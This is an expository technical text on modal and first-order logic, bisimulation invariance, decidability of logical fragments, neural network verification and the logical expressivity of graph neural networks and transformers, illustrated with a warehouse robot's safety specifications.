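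### Modal logic as a part of first-order logic

First-order logic can describe the same structures using variables for states, a predicate for each label and a symbol R for the arrows. A standard translation turns each modal formula φ into a first-order formula STₓ(φ) about a state x:

STₓ(p) = P(x)
STₓ(¬φ) = ¬STₓ(φ)
STₓ(φ ∧ ψ) = STₓ(φ) ∧ STₓ(ψ)
STₓ(◇φ) = ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ STᵧ(φ))
STₓ(□φ) = ∀y (R(x, y) → STᵧ(φ))

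Here y is a new variable each time. The formula that separated the robots becomes

∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z (R(y, z) ∧ Halted(z))).

When a modal formula is translated into first-order logic, each quantifier ranges only over the successors of a state already mentioned. First-order logic in general has no such restriction, so it can express more. By van Benthem's theorem, a first-order formula φ(x) is equivalent to the translation of a modal formula if and only if it is invariant under bisimulation, meaning that it has the same truth value at any two bisimilar states.

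The invariance result above proves one direction. The classical proof of the other uses compactness, the fact that a set of first-order formulas has a model if each of its finite subsets has one. Let φ be invariant, and consider the set of all modal formulas that follow from φ. If this set implies φ, then by compactness some finite subset does too, and the conjunction of that subset is a modal formula equivalent to φ.

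To show that the collection implies φ, let w be any state that satisfies every formula in it. By compactness, some state v satisfies φ and agrees with w on every modal formula. The two states need not be bisimilar, so the proof takes what *Characterization and definability in modal first-order fragments* (2010) calls a "detour". It enlarges both structures to saturated ones without changing which first-order formulas are true of v and w. In the enlarged structures, agreement on modal formulas does imply bisimilarity, so φ is also true of w.

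#### Rosen's version for finite structures

Eric Rosen proved that the theorem also holds over finite structures. This does not follow from van Benthem's version. For example, a formula with no finite models is trivially invariant over finite structures, but may still distinguish two bisimilar infinite ones. The classical proof does not carry over either, because it relies on compactness, which fails for finite structures. Every finite subset of the sentences "there are at least n states", one for each n, has a finite model, but the whole set does not.

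Other well-known theorems about first-order logic also fail when restricted to finite structures. Van Benthem, ten Cate and Yang (2026), in *When do modal definability and preservation theorems transfer to the finite?*, give Craig interpolation and the Łoś–Tarski theorem as examples and treat Rosen's result as one of a few deep exceptions.

*Elementary Proof of the van Benthem-Rosen Characterisation Theorem* (Otto, 2003) gives a single game-based proof of both versions. Let φ be an invariant formula with at most q nested quantifiers, and let ℓ = 2^q − 1.

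1. The truth of φ at a state depends only on what lies within ℓ steps ahead. To show this, Otto compares the full structure with a copy cut off after ℓ steps, and adds spare copies of both to each side. Nothing leads to the spare copies, so by invariance they don't affect φ. In the game for first-order logic, the players may mark any states they like. Duplicator answers nearby moves by copying them and distant moves by using a fresh spare copy. The distance that counts as "nearby" halves each round, so q rounds are too few to expose the cut.
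2. Unfolding each structure into a tree, at least for the first ℓ steps, leaves φ's truth value unchanged. On trees of depth ℓ, surviving ℓ rounds of the bisimulation game is the same as surviving for ever. So φ cannot separate two states if Duplicator can survive ℓ rounds between them.
3. With finitely many basic facts, states fall into finitely many classes according to the ℓ-round game, and one modal formula describes each class. For one round from the late robot's state b, the formula is, leaving out the negated facts, moving ∧ ◇halted ∧ ◇collision ∧ □(halted ∨ collision). The disjunction of the formulas for the classes where φ is true is equivalent to φ.

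The bound on nesting cannot be improved. The property "a clear aisle lies at most 2^q − 1 steps ahead" needs only q nested quantifiers in first-order logic but 2^q − 1 nested modal operators, or 1,023 when q = 10. Modal logic can therefore express every bisimulation-invariant first-order property, but sometimes only with a very long formula.

According to Otto's handbook chapter, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is invariant under bisimulation. An engineer who writes a specification in modal logic doesn't need to check, because every modal formula is invariant. By the theorem, the engineer can still express every invariant first-order property.

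### Adding fixed points

Neither modal logic nor first-order logic can express "a collision is reachable", even though it always has the same truth value at bisimilar states. If some first-order formula expressed it, we could combine that formula with the formulas "there is no collision within n steps" for every n. Any finite number of these can be true together, since the collision may lie further ahead. By compactness, all of them could then be true together, which is impossible because a reachable collision is finitely many steps away. G ¬collision, read as a requirement on all runs from a state, is the negation of this property, so van Benthem's theorem, which covers only first-order properties, does not apply to it.

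The modal mu-calculus fills this gap by adding least and greatest fixed points to modal logic. "No collision is reachable" becomes

νZ. (¬collision ∧ □Z),

which denotes the largest set Z of states that are free of collisions and have all their successors in Z. On a finite structure, an algorithm can start with all states and keep removing those that violate the condition. For the five-state delivery robot with its safe policy, it removes only X and stops at {D, C, P, H}. If the policy drives when a person is in the aisle, the algorithm removes X, then P, then D, then C and H, and no state is left. Least fixed points, written μ, grow from the empty set instead, and μZ. (clear ∨ ◇Z) is CTL's EF clear. The mu-calculus contains all of CTL and CTL*.

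In 1996 David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz proved the counterpart of van Benthem's theorem for the mu-calculus. They showed that a monadic second-order formula about a state is invariant under bisimulation exactly when it is equivalent to a mu-calculus formula. Monadic second-order logic, which takes the place of first-order logic in this theorem, can also quantify over sets of states. It can therefore express "no collision is reachable from x" as "some set contains x, contains every successor of its members and contains no collision".

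The proof again uses trees. An invariant formula keeps its truth value when a structure is unfolded into a tree with many copies of every branch. On trees, a monadic second-order formula is equivalent to an automaton that reads the tree from the root down. Because every branch has many copies, the automaton does not need to count successors. It only needs to check which kinds of successor exist and whether all successors are of certain kinds, which ◇ and □ can express. Fixed points express the automaton's repeated steps.

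It was still unknown whether this theorem holds over finite structures when *Bisimulation Invariant Monadic-Second Order Logic in the Finite* (2019) appeared. The paper proves characterizations only for certain classes of very simple finite systems and reports that all attempts to settle the general case had failed.

Despite the theorem, the mu-calculus can't express every bisimulation-invariant property, because some can't be expressed even in monadic second-order logic. One example is the requirement that any two runs with the same readings take the same actions. Bisimilar systems have the same traces, so either both satisfy this requirement or neither does, but no mu-calculus formula expresses it.

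### What bisimilar states can hide

Consider two moving states, one with a single successor and the other with two. All three successors carry the label "halted" and loop back to themselves. Relating the moving states to each other, and every halted state on one side to every halted state on the other, gives a bisimulation. So no modal formula expresses "there are at least two distinct successors", although first-order logic can:

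∃y ∃z (y ≠ z ∧ R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z)).

A halted state whose only arrow goes to itself is bisimilar to each of two halted states whose only arrows go to each other. R(x, x) is true only of the first state, so no modal formula can express "this state leads to itself". The mu-calculus cannot express either property, since its formulas are also invariant under bisimulation.

The number of successors matters for safety when it corresponds to something in the real system. If the two halted states represent two independent brakes, an engineer may well want to require both. Labelling one state "main" and the other "backup" lets modal logic express this requirement as ◇main ∧ ◇backup.

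Ordinary bisimulation does not preserve probabilities. Suppose a state has two successors, one halted state and one collision state, and each successor is equally likely. The risk of a collision is 1/2. Adding a second copy of the collision state as a successor gives a bisimilar structure in which the risk is 2/3. Models with probabilities therefore need a version of bisimulation that also compares probabilities.

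Counting also matters when the graph is the agent's input rather than a map of its possible futures. A graph neural network computes a value for each node from the values of the node's neighbors, often by adding them up. Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* of such a network that accepts exactly the nodes with at least five neighbors labelled p. This network can distinguish bisimilar nodes, so a logic for it must be able to express counts.

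Self-loops rarely matter when arrows stand for time. For example, "the robot stays halted forever" is νZ. (halted ∧ □Z), which is true whether the robot remains in one halted state or alternates between two. A missing loop is more serious when arrows stand for knowledge, because an agent in a state without one has ruled out the actual situation and can count as "knowing" something false. Modal logic cannot check for a loop at a single state. But the formula □p → p holds at every state under every possible labelling exactly when every state has a loop, so designers can require loops throughout the model.

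Plain bisimulation also ignores the past. A robot that halted after a near miss is bisimilar to one that halted after an uneventful trip, if their futures match and no label records the near miss. Otto describes variants of the game that detect differences plain bisimulation misses. In one, players can also move backwards along arrows. In another, they can jump to any state, and in a third, they must match numbers of successors. Each variant has its own modal operators and its own theorem in the style of van Benthem and Rosen.

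### Should safety depend only on behavior?

These theorems suggest an argument for writing safety specifications in modal logic or the mu-calculus:

1. Whether an agent is safe in a state depends only on its behavior from there, that is, on what happens and on what can happen at each later point.
2. The labels record every fact that matters for safety, and the arrows record every possible step.
3. Bisimilar states have the same labels and can match each other's steps for ever, so they have the same behavior.
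4. A safety property should therefore never separate bisimilar states.
5. If the property is expressible in first-order logic, modal logic can express it, by van Benthem's theorem. If it is expressible in monadic second-order logic, the mu-calculus can, by the theorem of Janin and Walukiewicz.

Bisimulation's distinction between the late robot and the early one matters when someone can intervene during a run. For an operator with a stop button, it matters a great deal whether the moving robot is in b or in b₂, and once the model includes the operator's action, the runs themselves differ. If nothing can intervene, one could reasonably object that the distinction has nothing to do with behavior, because an observer who only watched complete runs could never tell the two robots apart.

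A different objection is that safety engineers care about construction as well as behavior. They want two brakes even if the model contains no situation in which one brake fails, because the model may be wrong. The argument assumes in its second premise that the model is right.

The weakest point of bisimulation as a definition of "same behavior" is that it depends on the labels, so the designer can make the relation as coarse or as fine as they like. If a structure has no labels and every state has a successor, any two states are bisimilar, and a robot that delivers parcels "behaves" just like one that crashes. If every state has its own label, no two distinct states in the structure are bisimilar. Blackburn and van Benthem concede that there is no unique answer to when two structures are the same, and for Otto the choice of bisimulation determines which features of a model carry information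 and which are artefacts.

In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) trained agents to collect flags in a building without being caught by cameras. With three agents, the environment has about 820 million states, so they checked PCTL constraints on a much smaller abstract model. One such constraint was that the probability of every agent being caught is below 0.15. They defined a bisimulation to carry the results back to the full environment. Their procedure builds the abstract model automatically except for the labelling function, which needs some domain expertise. For the flag task, that means knowing the room layout and the bounds on each camera's chance of detecting an agent.

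If two states are bisimilar but an engineer thinks only one of them is safe, the model has left something out. Often the engineer can fix this by adding a label, such as "near miss" or "backup brake", and keep the specification in the same logic, but no theorem about bisimulation can identify which labels are missing.

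## What fragments of first-order logic can say about an agent

Van Benthem's theorem shows that modal logic can express only the first-order properties that are invariant under bisimulation, so it cannot express the requirement that an agent have two separate brakes. Full first-order logic can, but it is computationally harder to work with. How much harder depends on whether the designer wants to check a system or to reason about the requirements themselves.

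Checking a system is a model-checking problem, in which the structure is given. Model checking for first-order logic is decidable on a finite structure because an algorithm can try every element as the value of every variable. With n elements and k nested quantifiers, the algorithm takes about nᵏ steps, which is polynomial in n for any fixed formula.

Reasoning about requirements usually reduces to checking satisfiability, which means checking whether any structure makes a formula true. To find out whether requirements A and B guarantee C, designers can check whether A ∧ B ∧ ¬C is satisfiable. If it isn't, every possible system that meets A and B also meets C.

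Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that satisfiability for first-order logic is undecidable. One way to prove this is to write a formula that describes a computation as a grid. Each row lists the contents of a machine's memory at one moment, and the row above lists them one moment later. If the formula also requires that the machine never halts, it is satisfiable exactly when the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that satisfiability over finite structures is also undecidable.

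The grid requires that going right and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then right. A fragment of first-order logic restricts which variables or quantifier patterns a formula can use, and the decidable fragments below can't enforce this requirement. We can also get decidability by allowing only single runs as structures, which have no second dimension.

| Logic | Restriction | Cost of satisfiability |
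|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | none | undecidable |
| FO² | two variables | NEXPTIME-complete |
| C² | two variables, with counting | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Guarded fragment | every quantifier needs a guard | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic on runs | the structure is a single run | decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time |
| LTL | the structure is a single run | PSPACE-complete |

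PSPACE problems can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula. NEXPTIME problems can be solved in exponential time by an algorithm whose guesses are always right, and 2EXPTIME problems can be solved in doubly exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

### Two variables

In the next few examples, the structure is a snapshot of a larger warehouse. Its elements are robots, people and aisles, and In(x, y) means that x is in aisle y.

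The two-variable fragment, FO², allows only the variables x and y, but a formula may use them again. "No robot moves in an aisle that contains a person" is

∀x ∀y ((Robot(x) ∧ Moving(x) ∧ In(x, y)) → ¬∃x (Person(x) ∧ In(x, y))).

The inner ∃x starts afresh, so the formula relates a robot, an aisle and a person with two variables.

FO² cannot express "no aisle contains two robots". This property holds in a warehouse that has two aisles with one robot in each, but not in a warehouse that has two aisles with two robots in each. An FO² formula can only relate two elements at a time, and both warehouses contain the same kinds of pair. For any robot in either warehouse, there is an aisle that it is in, an aisle that it isn't in, and another robot. For any aisle, there is a robot inside, a robot outside, and another aisle. Every choice of element in one warehouse therefore has a match in the other,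 so no FO² formula is true in one and false in the other.

The two-variable fragment, FO², is decidable because every satisfiable formula is true in some finite structure whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, so an algorithm can search all structures up to that size. Model checking also takes less computation than for full first-order logic. On a structure with n elements, the algorithm can store a table of at most n² pairs for each part of the formula, so its running time is polynomial in the size of both the structure and the formula.

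### Counting

C² adds quantifiers such as ∃≤1 ("at most one") and ∃≥5 ("at least five"). The requirement that was out of reach becomes

∀y (Aisle(y) → ∃≤1 x (Robot(x) ∧ In(x, y))).

C² still can't express "no three robots are all close to one another", which a designer might want so that a person can always get past. Suppose each of six robots is close to exactly two others. They may form two triangles or a single ring of six. In both cases, every robot has two others nearby and three further away, so C² can't distinguish the two arrangements, even though only the triangles break the rule. Three variables are enough to express the violation, as ∃x ∃y ∃z (Near(x, y) ∧ Near(y, z) ∧ Near(z, x)), provided that no robot counts as near itself.

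The color refinement algorithm determines whether C² can separate two graphs. It colors each node by its label, then repeatedly recolors every node according to its current color and the number of neighbors it has of each color, until the grouping stops changing. If both graphs end up with the same number of nodes of each color, no C² formula separates them. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) gives a larger example of two 20-node graphs in which every node has three neighbors. They receive identical colorings, although only one contains rings of four nodes. Such failures are rare among random graphs and become rarer as the graphs grow, but a warehouse floor plan with many identical aisles is the kind of regular structure on which color refinement fails.

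Satisfiability for C² is in the same complexity class as for FO², but the algorithm can't simply search finite structures, because some C² formulas are true only in infinite ones. An example is "every log entry has exactly one successor, no two entries have the same successor, and some entry has no predecessor".

### Guards

The guarded fragment, which Hajnal Andréka, Johan van Benthem and István Németi introduced in 1998, puts no limit on the number of variables. Each quantifier must instead come with a guard, a basic fact that contains all the variables still free in the part of the formula that it governs. The translation of modal logic has this shape, with R(x, y) as the guard. Guards can also be facts about three or more things. If Handover(x, y, z) means that robot x passes a parcel to robot y in aisle z, then

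∀x ∀y ∀z (Handover(x, y, z) → ¬∃w (In(w, z) ∧ Person(w)))

states that no person is in the aisle during a handover.

The fragment can't express that authority passes down a chain of command, so that if x can stop y and y can stop z, then x can stop z. The obvious formula relates x, y and z, but each fact about who can stop whom contains only two of them.

No guarded formula can express that authority passes down a chain, as a pair of structures shows. In the first, a director can stop a manager, the manager can stop a robot, and the director can also stop that robot. The second has two of each. Director 1 can stop manager 1, who can stop robot 1, but director 1 can stop only robot 2 directly. The same holds for director 2 with the numbers swapped. A guarded formula can follow only one link at a time, and each link leads to the same kind of person or robot in both structures. Every guarded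 formula therefore has the same truth value in both, although authority passes down the chain only in the first.

Every satisfiable guarded formula is true in some structure shaped roughly like a tree, and decision procedures use this. Deciding satisfiability takes doubly exponential time, or singly exponential time if there is a fixed limit on how many things a fact can relate. If designers require several relations to be transitive, as a relation of authority should be, satisfiability becomes undecidable in general.

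### Order along a run

First-order logic can also describe a run. The elements are the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the relation < between them and a predicate for each label. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that on such structures first-order logic has the same expressive power as a temporal logic with "until" and its past counterpart, "since". Dov Gabbay and colleagues showed in 1980 that formulas about the whole run don't need "since", so LTL and first-order logic express the same properties of runs.

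Translating from LTL is easy. For instance, G (person → X halted) becomes

∀x (Person(x) → ∃y (x < y ∧ ¬∃z (x < z ∧ z < y) ∧ Halted(y))),

where the part about z ensures that y is the very next position. Three variables are enough for any LTL formula. The reverse translation is the hard part of Kamp's theorem, and it can make a formula enormously longer, which is consistent with the large gap between the costs in the table.

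Neither logic can express "the robot tests its brakes at every even-numbered step" if the robot may also test them at odd-numbered steps. If one run skips the test only at step n and another skips it only at step n + 1, exactly one of them meets the requirement, because one skipped step is even and the other is odd. But no first-order formula with q nested quantifiers can distinguish the two runs when n is at least 2^q. LTL can express the stricter requirement that the robot tests its brakes at even-numbered steps and at no others, as test ∧ G (test ↔ X ¬test), because each step then determines what must happen at the next.

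### Reachability

On a run, ∃x Collision(x) means "a collision eventually happens", since every element is a position that the run will reach. In a branching structure, the same formula does not mean "a collision is reachable", because some elements may be unreachable states, and the only relation, R, covers single steps. The compactness argument in the previous section showed that no first-order formula expresses "a collision is reachable" on all structures, but it relied on infinite ones, so some formula might still work on all finite structures.

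No first-order formula over the transition relation and state labels can express that a collision is reachable from the dock. Take two long, separate chains of states. In structure A, the first chain leads from the dock to a collision, and the second leads from an unlabelled state to an unlabelled state. Structure B is the same except that the two final states are swapped, so the collision is at the end of the second chain. A collision is reachable from the dock only in A. By Hanf's locality theorem, a formula with q nested quantifiers has the same truth value in two finite structures if every kind of neighborhood, out to a radius that depends on q, occurs equally often in both. If the chains are long enough, no neighborhood contains both ends of a chain, so A and B have the same neighborhoods in the same numbers and the formula has the same truth value in both.

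Engineers can still use first-order logic to check a guess about which states are reachable. They propose a formula Inv(x) and check three first-order conditions: every initial state satisfies it, no arrow leads from a state that satisfies it to one that doesn't, and no collision state satisfies it. Together, these conditions imply that no collision is reachable. For the delivery robot with its safe policy, Inv(x) can be ¬Collision(x), because the only arrow into X comes from X itself. In larger systems, finding a suitable Inv is often the hard part.

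Another option is to add recursion. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, use a rule of the form

Reach(x) ← Start(x) ∨ ∃y (Reach(y) ∧ R(y, x)),

which an algorithm applies until it adds no new states. In the guarded fragment, designers can add fixed points for the same purpose without making satisfiability undecidable or moving it to a higher complexity class.

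### Some input in X gives an output in Y

Formulas can also describe the network itself, with real numbers as the elements. The check on a single step of a policy f is easiest to state as a search for a counterexample:

∃x (x ∈ X ∧ f(x) ∈ Y).

Here X contains the inputs of interest and Y contains the unacceptable outputs, so the policy passes if the formula is false.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps some input in X to an output in Y, where X and Y are given by linear inequalities. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is easy to check, but that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every other problem with such certificates. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

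The certificate records, for each ReLU unit, whether the unit's input is negative. Once these choices are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable x, if one exists, in polynomial time. With k ReLU units there are 2ᵏ combinations, so trying them all takes polynomial time if k has a fixed limit. An earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues used the input x itself as the certificate, but Sälzer and Lange point out that this proof does not limit how many digits x needs. Their own proof provides a limit, because any linear program with a solution has one of polynomial length.

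To show that the problem is hard, they encode a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Since inputs can be any real number, the network also computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, and Y requires this output to be 0. A clause with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 if they are all 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. Finally, Y requires the clause outputs to add up to the number of clauses. The corresponding part of Katz and colleagues' construction was ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small ε. It was supposed to exclude values well between 0 and 1, but it is also 0 at x = ½.

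The problem is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output if the number of inputs can grow. Grohe and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that it is also hard with one input and one output if the number of layers can grow. They encode all the true and false values in the binary digits of a single number and ask whether the network's output is ever nonzero. Fixing both the number of inputs and the number of layers makes this question solvable in polynomial time, but real policies can have thousands of inputs.

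### Quantifiers over the real numbers

Some questions about a policy need more than one kind of quantifier, for example "for every position of the person, is there a speed at which the network outputs 'halt'?" For ReLU networks, all such first-order questions are decidable. A formula can define y = ReLU(v) as (v > 0 ∧ y = v) ∨ (v ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0), so it can define the whole network, and Alfred Tarski showed how to decide any first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. His method replaces formulas that have quantifiers with equivalent ones without them. For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once a statement has no quantifiers or variables, it can be decided by comparing known numbers.

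This doesn't conflict with Church and Turing's result, which concerns whether a formula is true in some structure, because here the structure is fixed as the real numbers. Fixing the structure doesn't always make truth decidable, since first-order truth about the whole numbers with addition and multiplication is undecidable. Tarski's method works partly because no first-order formula about the reals picks out the whole numbers. Adding the sine function can make truth undecidable, because the zeros of sine are evenly spaced and a formula can use them to pick out the whole numbers.

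Many networks use the exponential function. The sigmoid activation, for instance, is σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and attention in transformers usually computes its weights with exponentials. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether truth about the reals remains decidable with the exponential added, and nobody knows. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the one-step check is decidable for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. The one-step check uses only ∃, while Tarski's question covers every combination of quantifiers. The two problems can still be equivalent because every first-order formula about the reals with the exponential is equivalent to one that uses only ∃. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie have shown that the answer to Tarski's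 question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

The open problem concerns exact answers. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks if the verifier may be wrong by a small margin ε, so that it can accept an output of −ε when the required output is at least 0. Engineers can usually allow for this margin by slightly enlarging the set of unacceptable outputs.

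### Querying the function or the weights

Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compare two first-order languages for asking questions about a trained network. FO(R) is first-order logic over the real numbers with an extra symbol F for the function that the network computes. It treats the network as a black box. Suppose the robot halts when F(x) ≥ 0, and that it drove on a reading a. The formula

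F(x) ≥ 0 ∧ ∀y (F(y) ≥ 0 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

is true of the readings closest to a on which the robot would have halted, where d measures distance.

FO(SUM) works on the network as a graph. Its variables range over neurons rather than real numbers, and its formulas can use the weights w, the constants b, arithmetic, and sums over sets of neurons. A formula can calculate the value of each hidden neuron u from the layer before it:

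val(u) = ReLU(b(u) + Σ w(x, u) · val(x)),

where the sum covers all neurons x with a connection to u. A second calculation can leave out some neuron z. The query |eval − eval_z| < ε, where eval and eval_z are the outputs with and without z, then finds the neurons that hardly affect the output on a given reading. FO(R) cannot express this, since two networks can compute the same function with different neurons.

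The languages are easier to compare on model-agnostic queries, whose answers depend only on the function F that the network computes. FO(SUM) can express some that FO(R) can't, such as whether the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero, for networks with one input and one hidden layer. To prove that FO(R) can't express this query, Grohe and colleagues use sawtooth functions with one upward tooth for each member of a finite set S₁ and one downward tooth of the same size for each member of a finite set S₂. The integral is zero exactly when the sets are equally large, and first-order logic over the reals can't compare the sizes of two arbitrary finite sets.

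In the other direction, the main theorem of the 2024 paper is that FO(SUM) can express every FO(R) query that multiplies variables only by constants, if the number of inputs and layers is fixed. This is unexpected because FO(R) quantifies over infinitely many real numbers and FO(SUM) only over finitely many neurons. The proof divides the space of real values into finitely many cells, on each of which the network is linear, and uses tuples of neurons to represent the cells. Grohe (2026) notes in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* that it is an open question whether the theorem extends to queries that multiply variables together.

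With no limit on the number of layers, FO(SUM) can express only those model-agnostic queries that have the same answer for every network, so it cannot express even "is F(0) = 0?" The reason is again locality. Grohe and colleagues place two small networks that compute different functions in the middle of two long chains, one in each, and connect the chains so that only one determines the output. Exchanging the small networks changes the function the whole network computes, but any given FO(SUM) formula has the same answer before and after the exchange if the chains are long enough.

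Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) add recursion, so that one rule can evaluate a network of any depth. Unrestricted recursion can square a number at every step, producing 2 to the power 2ⁿ on a chain of n connections. They therefore define a "scalar" version in which a formula can't multiply two recursively computed values, and prove that its queries take polynomial time. This version can't express "is F ever different from 0?" unless P = NP, because that question is NP-hard. They conjecture that even unrestricted recursion can't express every FO(R) query that multiplies only by constants.

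A stronger language can express all of these queries at any depth if the number of inputs is fixed. Its programs can create new elements as they run, so they can construct the cells layer by layer, and the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the depth. With no limit on the rounds, the language can express any computation on networks with rational weights, so its programs are not guaranteed to halt.

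## Which logical fragments match neural networks, and what checking them costs

FO(R) and FO(SUM) describe one given network. Another line of research studies which formulas the networks of a whole architecture, such as the transformer, can compute. Researchers treat both networks and formulas as classifiers, functions that return yes or no for every input. The input may be a string of tokens, such as an agent's log, or a node in a labelled graph.

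An architecture matches a logic if the two define the same classifiers. Proving a match requires two results. The first is that for every choice of weights, some formula is true of exactly the inputs the network accepts. Verifiers need this direction because it turns the network into a formula that logical algorithms can process. The second is that for every formula, some network accepts exactly the inputs on which the formula is true. Designers then know that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Each network must handle inputs of every size with the same weights.

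### Graph networks and graded modal logic

Graded modal logic adds operators ◇≥k to modal logic, where ◇≥k φ means that at least k successors satisfy φ. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that graph neural networks, which update each node's values layer by layer, can compute a first-order property of nodes if and only if graded modal logic can express it.

To build a network from a formula, we give each subformula φ its own entry x_φ, which is 1 at nodes where φ is true and 0 elsewhere. For ◇≥k φ, a layer computes

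min(1, max(0, Σ x_φ(u) − k + 1)),

where the sum covers all successors u. The result is 1 if at least k successors satisfy φ, and 0 otherwise.

The opposite direction uses bisimulation. Every layer gives the same values to two nodes related by a bisimulation that also matches numbers of successors. By the counting version of the van Benthem–Rosen theorem, graded modal logic can express any first-order property that this relation preserves.

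The restriction to first-order properties leaves out some networks. A network that adds up the values of each node's neighbors can accept the nodes with more neighbors labelled p than neighbors labelled q, and no first-order formula expresses this. In 2025, Bernardo Cuenca Grau, Eva Feng and Przemysław Wałęga obtained exact matches by limiting the networks rather than the properties. In their bounded networks, copies of the same value among a node's neighbors have no effect beyond the k-th. With finitely many labels, such a network can produce only finitely many values in each layer, so a formula can list the cases. Bounded networks match graded modal logic, and those with k = 1 match ordinary modal logic.

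Some graph networks also have a global readout, which gives every node a summary of the whole graph. These networks can compute every property expressible in C², two-variable logic with counting. In 2025, Hauke and Wałęga resolved an open question by proving that they can also compute some first-order properties that C² cannot express.

### Soft attention and the past

For transformers, the natural logics are temporal. The formula P φ ("previously") is true at a position if φ is true at some earlier position. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that LTL with P as its only temporal operator matches transformers under these assumptions:

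- Every number comes from a fixed finite set, such as the 32-bit floating-point numbers.
- The network uses soft attention, so it spreads its attention weights over many positions.
- Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. This is called strict masking.
- The network has no positional encoding, the extra input that normally tells a transformer where each token stands.

Translating a network into logic takes one formula for each number the network computes and each value v that number can have. The formula is true at exactly the positions where the number equals v. Most operations combine a fixed count of numbers, so the formula can list all the combinations that produce v. Attention is harder because it adds up one term for each earlier position. But the attention weights sum to 1, and each nonzero weight is at least the smallest positive value the network can represent,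 so only a limited number of weights can be nonzero. The formula therefore only has to count up to a fixed threshold, which can be expressed with P. For example, P(φ ∧ P φ) means that φ was true at two or more earlier positions.

In the other direction, the network again has an entry for each subformula. To compute P ψ, each position spreads its attention equally over the earlier positions where ψ is true. If there are too many of these, every weight rounds to zero and the entry is wrongly 0. A second layer corrects this. Suppose the weights round to zero whenever attention is split over more than one position, and ψ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first layer is right at positions 2 and 3 but wrong at 4 and 5, which each have two earlier positions where ψ is true. The second layer attends only to earlier positions where ψ is true and the first layer output 1. For positions 4 and 5,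 that leaves only position 3, so the second layer gives the right answer at both.

Most transformers in use let each position attend to itself as well, which makes them less expressive under the other assumptions. When a string starts with "bb", such a network computes the same values for both tokens, so it can't detect that there are two. In training, it reached at most 95.8% accuracy at recognizing such strings, while a strictly masked network reached 100%.

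### A permission that switches back and forth

Suppose an operator can grant and revoke a robot's permission to enter an aisle. The robot's log is a string of the tokens g (grant), r (revoke) and i (idle step). The robot has permission if it was granted and not revoked since, which LTL writes as

¬r S g.

The formula φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. A permission classifier should accept a log if ¬r S g is true just after the last token.

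Formulas that use only P can handle a limited number of switches. If permission can switch at most three times (on, off and on again), a suitable formula is

(P g ∧ ¬P(r ∧ P g)) ∨ P(g ∧ P(r ∧ P g)).

Either a grant happened and no revocation followed, or a grant, a revocation and another grant happened in that order. Each further switch needs another level of nesting.

No single formula of this kind can track permission in every log. For example, the robot has permission at the end of the log grgrg but not at the end of grgr. A formula without nested operators can only test which tokens have occurred, and g and r have occurred in both logs. With two levels, a formula can also test what came before each token. The final g in grgrg comes after a g and an r, but so does the second g in both logs, so the formula still can't distinguish them. Li and Cotterell prove that, for every K, no formula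 with at most K nested operators can distinguish K repetitions of "gr" followed by a g from K repetitions alone. No transformer that meets their assumptions can therefore track permission in logs of every length.

They also give a quick test that uses the smallest finite automaton for the property, a machine that reads one token at a time and moves between finitely many states. Past-only formulas can express the property exactly when this automaton never returns to a state it has left. The automaton for permission has two states, "permitted" and "not permitted", and can return to either after leaving it, so past-only formulas cannot express permission.

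#### What training found

Li and Cotterell trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Each network had 15 runs per task. Two tasks are close to the permission problem. One is to recognize strings that end with b, which is like permission in a log with no idle steps, where permission just means that the last token is g. The other is like permission with idle steps, except that it also forbids a certain token before the last grant. Each task has a mirror image that past-only formulas can express.

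| Task | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with b | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Starts with b | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Similar to permission | 90.0% | 71.1% | 100% |
| Mirror image of that task | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |

The LSTM results show that the training data were good enough to learn from. The transformer results agree with the theorem but don't follow from it, because the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length. At 500 tokens, 32-bit attention can still cover every earlier position, and a large enough transformer could in principle handle all strings up to that length, but training didn't find a solution that did.

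### Other kinds of attention

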